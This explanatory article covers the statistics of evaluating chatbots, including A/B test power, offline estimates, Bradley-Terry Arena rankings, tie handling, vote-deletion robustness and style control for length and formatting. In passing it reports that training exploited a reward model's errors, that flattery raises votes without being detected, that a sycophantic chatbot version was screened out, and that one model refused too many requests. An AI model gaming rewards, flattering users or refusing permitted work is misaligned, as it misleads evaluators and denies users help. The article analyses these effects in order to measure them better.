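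With only 200 ratings per policy, the first test had about a 52% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.3 stars and a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.1. An observed gap below about 0.29 stars would not have been significant on a two-tailed test. If the real gap had been 0.1, the observed gap would have had to be about three times as large to reach significance.

A team choosing which version to enter needs much less data than a researcher trying to show that one method is better. If both versions cost the same to run, the team should enter the one with the higher average, even if the difference is not statistically significant. With 200 ratings per version and a real gap of 0.3 stars, it would pick the worse version about 2% of the time. With a real gap of 0.1 stars, it would do so about 25% of the time, but each mistake would lower its average rating by only 0.1 stars. MILABOT's team was right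 to keep using its two leading policies, but the same data did not justify claiming that Q-learning was the better method.

### Estimates made before the live tests

Live ratings are slow to collect, so the team first tried to predict how the policies would perform. It used three kinds of offline estimate, all made from existing data.

| Policy | Estimated user score from old conversations | Average crowdworker grade | Total reward in simulation | Live score in the first test |
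|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy REINFORCE | 2.45 | 2.61 | −7.30 | 2.86 |
| Q-learning AMT | 2.08 | 2.64 | −6.54 | 3.15 |
| Supervised AMT | 2.06 | 2.63 | −6.46 | 2.80 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | 1.29 | Not given | −10.19 | 2.84 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | 0.94 | Not given | −24.19 | 2.74 |
| Evibot + Alicebot | Not given | 2.25 | −11.33 | 2.86 |

To estimate user scores, the team reweighted conversations that an earlier version had held with Alexa users. Each reply had the same reward as in REINFORCE's training. Its weight was the ratio of the new policy's probability of giving that reply to the old policy's, so a reply that was twice as likely under the new policy counted double. In principle, the weight should also include the ratios for all earlier replies in the conversation, but multiplying so many ratios makes the estimate very unstable. The team therefore used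 only the current reply's ratio, which makes the estimate more stable but biased.

REINFORCE's estimate of 2.45 was 18% higher than Q-learning's, the next best. But REINFORCE was the only policy the team had trained to maximise this estimate, an advantage that Serban and colleagues warn readers about. With live users, REINFORCE had no overall advantage over Q-learning. The estimates also can't be read as star ratings, since Supervised Learned Reward's was 0.94 and the lowest rating a user can give is 1.

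The order of the estimates was more useful than their size. Supervised Learned Reward came last both offline and live, and the two policies with the highest estimates also had the highest live scores among the trained policies. But the estimates greatly exaggerated the differences between policies. REINFORCE Learned Reward's estimate was barely half that of REINFORCE, yet its live score was only 0.02 stars lower.

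The simulation had a similar flaw, because it scored each policy's replies using Supervised AMT's own predictions. It classified each user message by its purpose, its sentiment and whether it was generic, which gave 60 possible types. For each turn, it drew a real recorded conversation ending in a message of the right type. The policy chose a reply, Supervised AMT's network predicted how crowdworkers would grade it, and another model predicted the type of message the user would send next. Replies predicted to be "very poor" earned −2 and "excellent" ones +2. Unsurprisingly, Supervised AMT earned the highest total reward.

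The crowdworkers' grades for single replies were precise, with margins of error of about 0.04, but they did not predict the live result. Supervised AMT scored 0.38 grades higher than the simple rule offline but 0.06 stars lower live, where the margin of error was 0.30.

Meta had the same problem with a much larger system. Nie and colleagues used a reward model to compare answers from each new version of Meta's chat characters with the previous version's. On conversations sampled from users, version 12 scored higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of cases, while the figure for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. In the live test, version 12 raised the breadth of engagement by only 0.05% and lowered its depth by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. Under a second reward model, trained on conversations collected inside the company,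 version 12 had scored higher in only 43.7% of cases.

Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The 65% limit is based on very few live tests, so other teams should not simply copy it.

### Online tests of chatbots in 2026

Companies still use the same basic design as MILABOT's team, usually with far more users and rarely with star ratings as the main measure. *CharacterFlywheel* describes seven-day tests in which the new version and the current one typically each get 10% of traffic. The tests measure breadth, which is the average share of periods in the week in which users engaged with the characters, and depth, which is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once.

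Even with random assignment, a new version can distort depth by changing who is included in the average. Suppose 50 users of the old version send ten messages each. The new version keeps all 50 at the same level and attracts five more people, who send two messages each. Depth falls from 10 to 510 / 55 = 9.3 messages per user, although nobody has used the characters less. Counting everyone assigned to a version, including those who sent no messages, avoids this problem.

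*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) reports a two-week test on 10% of traffic that compared a specially trained model with an existing one. All six measures, including the value of goods sold, the number of active users and the number of conversation turns, rose by between 1.77% and 5.07%. The largest p-value was 0.006, below the corrected threshold of 0.0083 (5% divided by six), so all six gains remain significant after the correction, unlike most of Q-learning's leads. None of the six measures is based on asking users whether they were satisfied.

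Other teams run small tests in quick succession. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of tests on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each round, a group of AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed changes to the chatbot's standing instructions. Clinicians reviewed the proposals, and up to three new versions then ran against the current one for about 48 hours. The main measure was the share of users who came back the next day. The team adopted the version with the largest gain, even if the gain was not statistically significant, provided the version passed separate checks for unsafe and sycophantic replies. In one round, these checks ruled out a version whose replies were sycophantic 13.78% of the time, compared with 2.72% for the current version.

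In seven of the eight rounds, a new version appeared to be better, but only two of those results were significant. The team tested 19 new versions in all. Even if none had any real effect, about one would be expected to pass the team's threshold, which is equivalent to a one-tailed 5% test.

Multiplying the seven measured gains together gives a total improvement of 29.4% in next-day return. Zhu and colleagues recognise that this is too high, because a version chosen for its large measured gain has usually been lucky. They therefore pull each gain towards the average effect of all 19 versions:

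adjusted gain = μ + b(measured gain − μ), with b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here μ is the average effect (1.02%), τ is the estimated spread of the true effects (1.88%), and s is the standard error of the measured gain. In the last round, the measured gain was 6.53% and s was 3.07%, so b = 0.27 and the adjusted gain is about 2.5%. The adjusted gains total 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

This is a sensible correction, but it depends heavily on μ, the average effect. If each of the seven adopted versions had the average effect, the total would be 1.0102⁷ − 1 = 7.4%, more than half of the adjusted improvement. A rough calculation from the published spread and the average standard error gives μ a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so an average effect of zero is quite possible. Zhu and colleagues' interval treats μ as known, which makes the result look more certain than it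 is. Next-day return across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but they don't treat this as confirmation because the app was changing in other ways.

Directly comparing the first and last versions would have avoided most of these assumptions. Slingshot AI did not keep a group of users on the original instructions because its policy forbids leaving people on a version it strongly believes is worse. That is reasonable for a mental-health service, but a team in a casual conversation competition has less reason to avoid this comparison. It could send a small, fixed share of its users to the original version throughout the season.

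## Turning many users' ratings or votes into a ranking

Organisers usually rank chatbots by their average score when users give star ratings, but they need a statistical model when users vote. The method can decide which chatbot wins, because frequent users, ties and dissatisfied minorities affect averages and votes differently.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The toy model of a rating introduced earlier, R = S + bx + e, needs one more term once many people are involved. When user j rates chatbot i, the rating is

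R_ij = S_i + b·x_i + g_j + e_ij.

As before, S_i is average satisfaction and b·x_i the effect of a trait that raises ratings without satisfying anyone. The new term, g_j, is the user's generosity, and e_ij covers mood, chance and anything peculiar to that conversation. With random assignment and enough users, the average g becomes nearly the same for every chatbot and the average e shrinks towards zero. The gap between the averages of chatbots A and B then approaches

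(S_A − S_B) + b(x_A − x_B).

The second part remains no matter how many people give ratings. If users on average give an extra 0.3 stars to a chatbot that sounds confident, and only A sounds confident, A's lead will still be 0.3 stars too large after a million ratings. A shift that affects all chatbots equally, such as a general rise in users' standards, cancels out when the organiser compares chatbots over the same period.

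Averaging also can't correct for a skewed pool of users. S_i is an average over whoever takes part, so if most of them are young men who like programming, more ratings only give a more precise estimate of what that group enjoys.

### Averaging over conversations or over people

Suppose 90 people each talk to a socialbot once and give it two stars, while ten enthusiasts each talk to it nine times and always give it four. The average over conversations is (90 × 2 + 90 × 4) / 180 = 3.0. If the organiser averages each person's ratings before averaging over people, the result is (90 × 2 + 10 × 4) / 100 = 2.2. The second average is lower because it counts each enthusiast once instead of nine times. For a prize, the average over people is usually safer, because a single fan can't raise it much by rating the socialbot repeatedly.

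Repeated ratings from one person also add less information than the same number of ratings from different people, because one person's ratings tend to be similar. If everyone gives m ratings and any two from the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n ratings are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the enthusiasts' 90 ratings are equivalent to only 18 independent ratings. A margin of error that treats all 90 as independent will be far too narrow.

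### Correcting for strict and generous raters

When each person rates several chatbots, the organiser can estimate how generous each person's ratings are and adjust for it. Suppose Ann gives chatbot A three stars and chatbot B two, while Ben, who never tries A, gives B four. Both chatbots average 3.0, but the only person who tried both preferred A. If Ben gave B two more stars than Ann did because he is a more generous rater, his four counts as a two on Ann's scale, and A leads by three stars to two. With only two people, though, Ben may instead have had a better conversation. With hundreds of people rating overlapping sets of chatbots, a statistical model can separate the two explanations fairly well.

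*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) applies this idea to chatbots. It estimates each system's score and each annotator's bias together from ratings of one to four stars. It starts by assuming that an annotator's bias is probably near zero, so a single harsh score doesn't lead to a large correction.

The many-facet Rasch model, common in the marking of exams and essays, also drops the assumption that the steps between grades are equal. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it for summaries of texts:

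log [P(grade c + 1) / P(grade c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

In this formula, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on a criterion such as fluency, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from grade c to the next. A strict rater lowers the odds of every higher grade by the same factor.

The effect of correcting for raters' strictness depends on who rated what. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), differences in strictness hid the differences between dialogues until the researchers modelled strictness. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams' creative proposals, four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Correcting for strictness still left the teams' scores unchanged, because every rater had scored every submission and each team therefore had the same mix of strict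 and generous raters.

A public contest with thousands of randomly assigned users has little need to correct for raters' strictness. The correction would also be hard to make, because there is no way to tell how strict a user is if they leave only one rating. It is more useful for a small panel of paid raters, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual models treat each rater's strictness as constant, although people may change as they work.

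### From votes to Arena points

A vote needs no correction for generosity, because one person judges both answers. But a model's plain share of wins depends on its opponents, and many pairs meet rarely or never. The Bradley-Terry model deals with both problems by giving each system a score s, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

A computer then finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Votes on one pair help predict votes on others because odds multiply along a chain. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds are 1.5 in each case. The odds of A beating C are therefore 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win rate of 69%.

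Chatbot Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system that adjusts players' scores after each game. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry scores, which are fitted to all the votes at once, because these scores are better for statistical estimation. Arena still shows them on a chess-like scale, where each 400 points of lead multiplies a chatbot's odds of winning by ten. A win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), so a chatbot that wins 60% of decisive votes against another has a lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points.

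Only gaps between scores have a meaning, since adding 100 points to every model would leave all the predictions the same. Arena settled the matter by fixing one model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 points, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. (They print the conversion as 400 times a score in natural logarithms, which would make the 70-point lead 162 points. The chess convention uses logarithms to base 10.)

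The margin of error follows from the number of votes. With 1,000 decisive votes and a win rate of 60%:

- The standard error of the win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155.
- The 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.0155 = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points.
- Near 60%, one percentage point is worth 400 / (ln 10 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 100 = 7.2 Arena points.
- The margin is therefore about 3.0 × 7.2 = 22 points.

The lead is 70 ± 22 points, or roughly 48 to 92. Smaller leads take far more votes to establish. A five-point lead means winning 50.7% of decisive votes, and it would take about 18,500 decisive votes between the two models to reduce the margin of error to five points. On a leaderboard, each model's votes against other opponents also help estimate the lead.

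### How to count ties

Suppose chatbot A wins 420 of 1,000 votes, chatbot B wins 280 and 300 are ties. If the organiser drops the ties, A's win rate is 420 / 700 = 60%, which gives it a rating lead of 70 points. Arena's method, as Huang and colleagues describe it, counts each win twice and each tie as one win for each side, so a tie is worth half a win. A's share is then (420 + 150) / 1,000 = 57%, and its lead is 49 points. A won only 42% of the votes outright, so it would be wrong to read the 49-point lead as meaning that A wins 57% of the time.

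Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to predict ties directly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two such extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson. Both add a quantity that sets how common ties are, and both make a tie less likely as the gap between two chatbots' scores grows. These extensions suit an organiser who wants to predict how often users will see no difference. Organisers should publish the share of ties with the scores, whichever method they use.

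### Reading overlapping intervals

Chiang and colleagues calculate a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning those whose interval lies entirely above its own. Suppose that A has 1,400 points, B 1,390 and C 1,380, each with a margin of 8 points either way. A's interval (1,392 to 1,408) overlaps B's (1,382 to 1,398), so both rank first. C's interval (1,372 to 1,388) overlaps B's but lies entirely below A's, so C ranks second.

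Two models therefore share first place when the votes so far don't show any model to be better than either, though one of the two may be better than the other. Chiang and colleagues choose their intervals so that, with high probability, no model is ranked below its true rank, but a model may well be ranked above it, especially if it is new and has few votes and a wide interval.

Requiring that two scores' confidence intervals not overlap is also a stricter test than necessary. If two independent scores each have a 95% margin of error of 8 points, their difference has a margin of √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 points. A 12-point gap is therefore significant at the 95% level even though the intervals overlap by four points. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model aren't quite independent, so anyone comparing two particular models should calculate an interval for their difference directly.

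None of these intervals allows for a bias that all voters share, or for a skewed pool of voters. They also depend on how the organiser treats errors in the model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 scattered around the model's predictions with about 1.7 times the variance expected from chance, so intervals calculated as if the model were exactly right would need to be about 30% wider. The "sandwich" method that Chiang and colleagues chose partly allows for this because it doesn't assume that the model is correct.

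### Where one score per model goes wrong

Bakshi and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it regularly underestimates the stronger chatbot's lead when two related chatbots are compared. Based on their results against other opponents, Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of decisive votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes, a lead of about 105 rating points instead of 73. Across all pairs, leads measured in log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied between versions of the same model, 1.26 times between different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times between other models from the same laboratory.

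A likely reason is that two near-copies share most of their traits, so voters choose between them on the few details that differ. Results between unrelated models are less predictable because voters' tastes differ. Related models also tie more often, so the size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. For versions of one model, the effect falls from 1.37 to 1.19 when ties count as half wins.

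The correction hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, so most readers can ignore it. But a developer who wants to know how often users will prefer a new version to the old one should look at votes between the two, because the difference in their published scores will probably understate that rate.

### When averages and votes disagree

Suppose 60% of users give chatbot A four stars and 40% give it one, while everyone gives chatbot B three. A averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 stars and B averages 3.0, so B ranks higher on ratings. If the same users instead vote for the chatbot they prefer, A wins 60% to 40%, a margin of 20 points.

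The vote ignores how strongly people feel. The 60% of users who prefer A rate it one star above B, and the 40% who prefer B rate A two stars below it, but each user has one vote. The average counts strength of feeling, but only by assuming that every step on the scale is worth the same, which can't be checked from the ratings. If the step from three stars to four were worth more than 1.33 times as much as the other steps, A would win on the average too, since 0.6 × 4.33 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.0, which equals B's average.

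Which result matters more depends on how the winner will be used. If each person can choose between A and B, A's majority support counts in its favor, and its critics can use B. If a company plans to put one chatbot in every customer's home, and 40% of customers will detest A, B is the safer choice. Publishing the share of one-star ratings beside the average would let readers judge for themselves.

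### When groups of users disagree

A single ranking can hide disagreement between groups as well as between individuals. If 60% of younger voters prefer chatbot A and 60% of older voters prefer chatbot B, then A wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of votes on a site where 80% of voters are young. In a population where only 35% are young, A would get 47% of votes and lose, so the site's ranking would be correct for its visitors but wrong for the population.

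The best recent attempt to measure how preferences differ between groups of people is HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, in groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then compared them. A statistical model gives each of the 28 language models a general score and an adjustment for each group, then weights the adjustments by the groups' shares in the census.

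Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Below it, the order depended on age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

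Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score and a tiny difference can shift a model several places. But chance should affect ethnic and political groups too, so it probably doesn't explain why age mattered more. The census weights correct for having too few older people, but not for the possibility that older people who do paid online studies differ from others their age. The statistical model also doesn't adjust separately for combinations of groups, such as older Republicans.

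Other evidence suggests that ratings don't always differ by age. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares models on marketing ideas, found broadly consistent ratings among people aged 25 to 64. Larger shifts appeared only in groups with fewer than 200 evaluations, such as people aged 65 to 74, who contributed 97. The task was narrower than HUMAINE's open conversations, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

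Small groups often cast too few votes for reliable comparisons between models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) looks for pairs of models on which groups have opposite preferences, using 15 models from HUMAINE. The smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes across the 105 possible pairs, an average of 13 per pair. If 60% of a group truly prefers one model, a majority of 13 decisive votes will still favour the other about 23% of the time. An organiser who publishes results by group should therefore set a minimum number of votes beforehand and show uncertainty intervals for the differences between groups.

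When voters disagree, there can be no chatbot that a majority prefers to every other. Suppose three equally large groups rank three chatbots A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, although no voter considers them equal. Such cycles seem to matter little on Arena, since Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow for them predicted new votes almost no better than those that don't.

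### How a few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes an organiser would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Refitting confirmed the changes they report, but deleting fewer votes might sometimes have been enough.

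Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the paper is inconsistent about which of them originally led. The second-place model had lost one battle to Vicuna 13B and another to StripedHyena Nous 7B, both much weaker models, and it moved into first place when those two votes were removed.

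Upsets have so much influence because each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning a battle, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units, while a loss pulls it down by 0.95, as much as 19 such wins would pull it up.

The researchers repeated the test on other sites run by the Arena team, on MT-bench (80 prepared questions with answers judged by experts), and on basketball results. They also tested rankings based on overlapping intervals, counting the top group as changed if any model joined or left it.

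| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change the leader | Deletions that change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | Not given |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

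Deleting two votes was enough to change the leader in Chatbot Arena, which shows that its top two models were practically level. In 1,000 battles between equal models, chance alone typically changes the number of wins by about 16, so a lead that depends on two votes is not good evidence that one model is better. After the researchers removed all the second-placed model's battles, they had to delete 38 votes to change the leader. Intervals don't fully solve the problem, because a model can still be just inside or just outside the top group.

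This doesn't mean the whole ranking is arbitrary, because Huang and colleagues deliberately picked the most damaging votes. When they instead deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials. Somebody who adds false votes can choose them just as carefully, but that is a security problem.

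The test also does not show that the two influential voters were wrong. When the researchers gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it preferred the GPT-4 answer each time, but one of the voters may have wanted something shorter or simpler. Even a model that wins 95% of its battles should lose one in twenty, so an organiser who deleted surprising defeats would exaggerate the lead of every strong model.

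Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. Having only six models, and perhaps a wider gap between the top ones, may matter as much. The basketball results also suggest this, because the winner of a game isn't decided by votes, yet 17 of 109,892 games determine which team ranks first.

A contest that must name one winner could hold a run-off between the models that share first place. If 55% of users truly prefer one of two finalists, about 780 decisive votes give an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-tailed test at the 5% level. If only 51% prefer it, the same chance requires about 19,600 decisive votes, and the organiser might do better to split the prize.

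### Combining several measures

Amazon tried to make the Alexa Prize ranking less dependent on ratings by adding other measures, such as the share of incoherent replies, the length of conversations and the range of topics. Venkatesh and colleagues describe three ways of combining them.

Stack ranking puts the socialbots in order on each measure and adds up their positions, with weights if some measures matter more. The total doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between them. Suppose socialbot A averages 3.20 stars with 25% incoherent replies, and B averages 3.19 stars with 10%. Each is first on one measure and second on the other, so with equal weights they tie, even though their ratings are nearly identical and B gives incoherent replies less than half as often.

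The winners circle, the points system described earlier, avoids this by using margins of error. The two socialbots that users rated highest get every point automatically, so the method can only sort the others and can't correct the users' ratings even if those two are incoherent. The confidence-bands method removes this automatic advantage by comparing each socialbot with the best two on each measure separately. With less data, measurements are noisier and margins are wider, so more socialbots earn the point under both methods.

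Giving each measure equal points also involves an unstated judgment about what matters. In Venkatesh and colleagues' example, bots 4 and 5 both score four out of ten, and both earn a point for the number of turns. Bot 5's other three points are for coherence and both kinds of user rating, while bot 4's are for staying on a topic and two measures of breadth.

Amazon's combined score had a correlation of 0.66 with users' ratings, and Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that it can substitute for them. But two of its ten components were user ratings, and the share of incoherent replies (−0.88) and median conversation length (0.81) each had a stronger correlation with ratings. The combined score is therefore a worse substitute for ratings than either of these simpler measures. It makes more sense as a way to reward qualities that a user can't notice in one short conversation, such as a wide vocabulary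 of topics, which had a correlation of only 0.07 with ratings.

HUMAINE publishes a separate ranking for each quality instead. xAI's Grok 3 came second for task performance but eighth for communication style, a difference that a combined score would have hidden. Separate rankings are less suitable for some qualities. When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the results were ties, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner, probably because few ordinary conversations test those qualities. For a quality that every entrant must have, an organiser can set a minimum standard before the contest, test it separately, and rank only the chatbots that pass.

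## Correcting scores for length, formatting and tone

A voter who compares two long answers about tax law may check neither and choose the one with more detail and neater headings. The ranking will then favour chatbots whose answers look good, however carefully the organiser computes it. Many people suspected this had happened in the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, placed near the top of Chatbot Arena. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an Interconnects newsletter article whose author read some of the model's battles, describes a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks. It also reports that a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused slightly too many requests, a problem unrelated to layout.

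The Arena organisers responded in August 2024 with style control, a version of the ranking that estimates the effect of length and formatting separately from each model's score.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method. For each answer, a program counts the tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, bold passages and list items. If f_A and f_B are one of these counts for answers A and B, the program calculates

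(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

and then normalises the result, which puts the four measures on a common scale. Dividing by the sum makes the measure depend on relative length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020 = 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20 / 60 = 0.33. The same formula is cruder for formatting. If only one answer has any headings, the result is 1, whether it has one heading or twelve.

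The four normalised differences, z₁ to z₄, become extra terms in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A computer finds the models' scores (s) and the style coefficients (γ) that together make the actual votes most probable. All models share the same four coefficients. The computer can separate a model's strength from its style mainly because a model's answers are longer in some battles than in others. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the length coefficient rises. If A's answers were always twice as long as B's, their battles alone couldn't show whether A won because of length or quality.

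LMSYS fitted the model with all four measures, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Measures included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters most by a wide margin. The coefficient for lists more than triples when the model leaves out length, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. Any trait that the model leaves out can distort the length coefficient in the same way.

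### One match worked by hand

Suppose two models with equal scores answer the same prompt. LMSYS does not define its final normalising step, so this example assumes the step divides each difference by its standard deviation across all battles. The standard deviations here, 0.25 for length and 0.5 for each kind of formatting, are invented.

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Difference over sum | After normalising | Times the coefficient |
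|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.199 |
| List items | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| Headings | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.048 |
| Bold passages | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.278. A's chance of winning is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−0.278) = 57%, although the models are equally strong. On Arena's scale, where one unit of log-odds is about 174 points, A's style gives it a 48-point advantage in this battle.

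An expected win moves a score less than an upset does, so the style terms change how much each result counts. Without style control, a win for either side would count for 0.5. With it, a win for A counts for 0.43, because the style terms raise A's predicted chance of winning to 57%, and a win for B counts for 0.57. Over many battles, this raises the scores of models that win with short, plain answers.

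The result depends heavily on the normalising step. If the standard deviations were twice as large, A's chance would be 53.5% and its style would be worth 24 points.

### Which models moved

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
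| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini fell furthest in the overall ranking, and Claude 3 Opus rose furthest. The effect was similar on hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its tables the model stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

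Correcting for formatting alone changed Claude 3 Opus's rank more than correcting for length alone, even though length has a much larger coefficient. A coefficient measures how voters respond to a given difference in style, while a model's change in rank also depends on how unusual its style is. Some of the changes in rank also reflect only small changes in score, because several models had nearly equal scores.

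### Earned credit and unearned credit

The corrected ranking is a ranking of substance only if the length coefficient measures the effect of length and nothing else. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, and gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes its answers both longer and better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making an answer one unit longer raises its log-odds of winning by 0.10 because it looks more thorough. The extra length usually also contains useful explanation, which adds another 0.15. The regression can't separate these two effects, so it estimates a coefficient of 0.25. The table shows the effect on a model, in Arena points, of each of three changes its developer could make.

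| Change | Gain in votes | Deduction for style | Change in corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a unit of padding | +17 | −43 | −26 |
| Adds a unit of useful explanation | +43 | −43 | 0 |
| Flatters the user without writing more | +35 | 0 | +35 |

The correction removes the points the model gained by padding, as intended, but it also removes all the points it gained by explaining more. The 35 points for flattery stay in the score because none of the four measures detects flattery. If flattering answers also tended to be longer, the length coefficient would include part of the effect of flattery, and the correction would subtract too much from the scores of models that write long answers without flattery. A model that flattered more than the length of its answers suggested would still keep some of the points it gained from flattery.

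Refusals may cause a similar error in the opposite direction. A refusal is usually short and often loses, so the regression may attribute those losses to length. A model that refused too many reasonable requests would then get back some of the points it deserved to lose, and this could account for part of Claude's rise. LMSYS mentioned refusal-related words as a possible extra measure but did not include them in the first version.

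Arena's newer correction for screen position is easier to defend. Appearing on the left doesn't make an answer better, so removing that advantage doesn't take away credit a chatbot has earned.

### What an experiment would need to do

Collecting more votes of the same kind can't separate the effect of padding on votes from the effect of explanation, because the two occur together in the answers that models write. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the style of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

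The effect of formatting is the easiest to measure. In a small, random share of battles, the site could remove the headings and bold type from one answer before showing it. Because the words would be the same, the resulting fall in win rate would measure the effect of the formatting. Length is harder to test, since a longer version with the same content has to be padded. Comparing an answer with a padded copy would give the 0.10 in the example above, while comparing it with a copy that adds real explanation would give the full 0.25. Someone would have to check that the padding added no content.

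The experiment would need far more votes for some traits than for others. If the published coefficients are right and refer to standard deviations, one standard deviation of extra length raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56.2%. Detecting that takes about 510 decisive votes, with 80% power in a two-tailed test at the 5% level. One standard deviation of extra bold type raises the chance to only 50.5%, and detecting that takes about 87,000 votes. An organiser should therefore start with length. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

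In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created deliberately flawed answers and studied how crowdworkers, experts and language models compared them. They report a concerning bias toward style over substance in the ratings of answers with factual errors. Because the researchers planted the flaws, they knew which answers were wrong, which nobody knows for an ordinary Arena vote. But the experiment mainly tests whether judges mark down bad content. It doesn't measure the effect of a heading or an extra paragraph, so it supports the worry behind style control but can't confirm the size of any coefficient.

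### Adding tone and emojis

In April 2025, the Arena team's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to tone. The team used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's side of each conversation as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. They added these labels and the number of emojis to the four earlier measures.

Cheerful answers did better. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so they seem to have made almost no difference once the model accounted for tone. After the correction, Grok 3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

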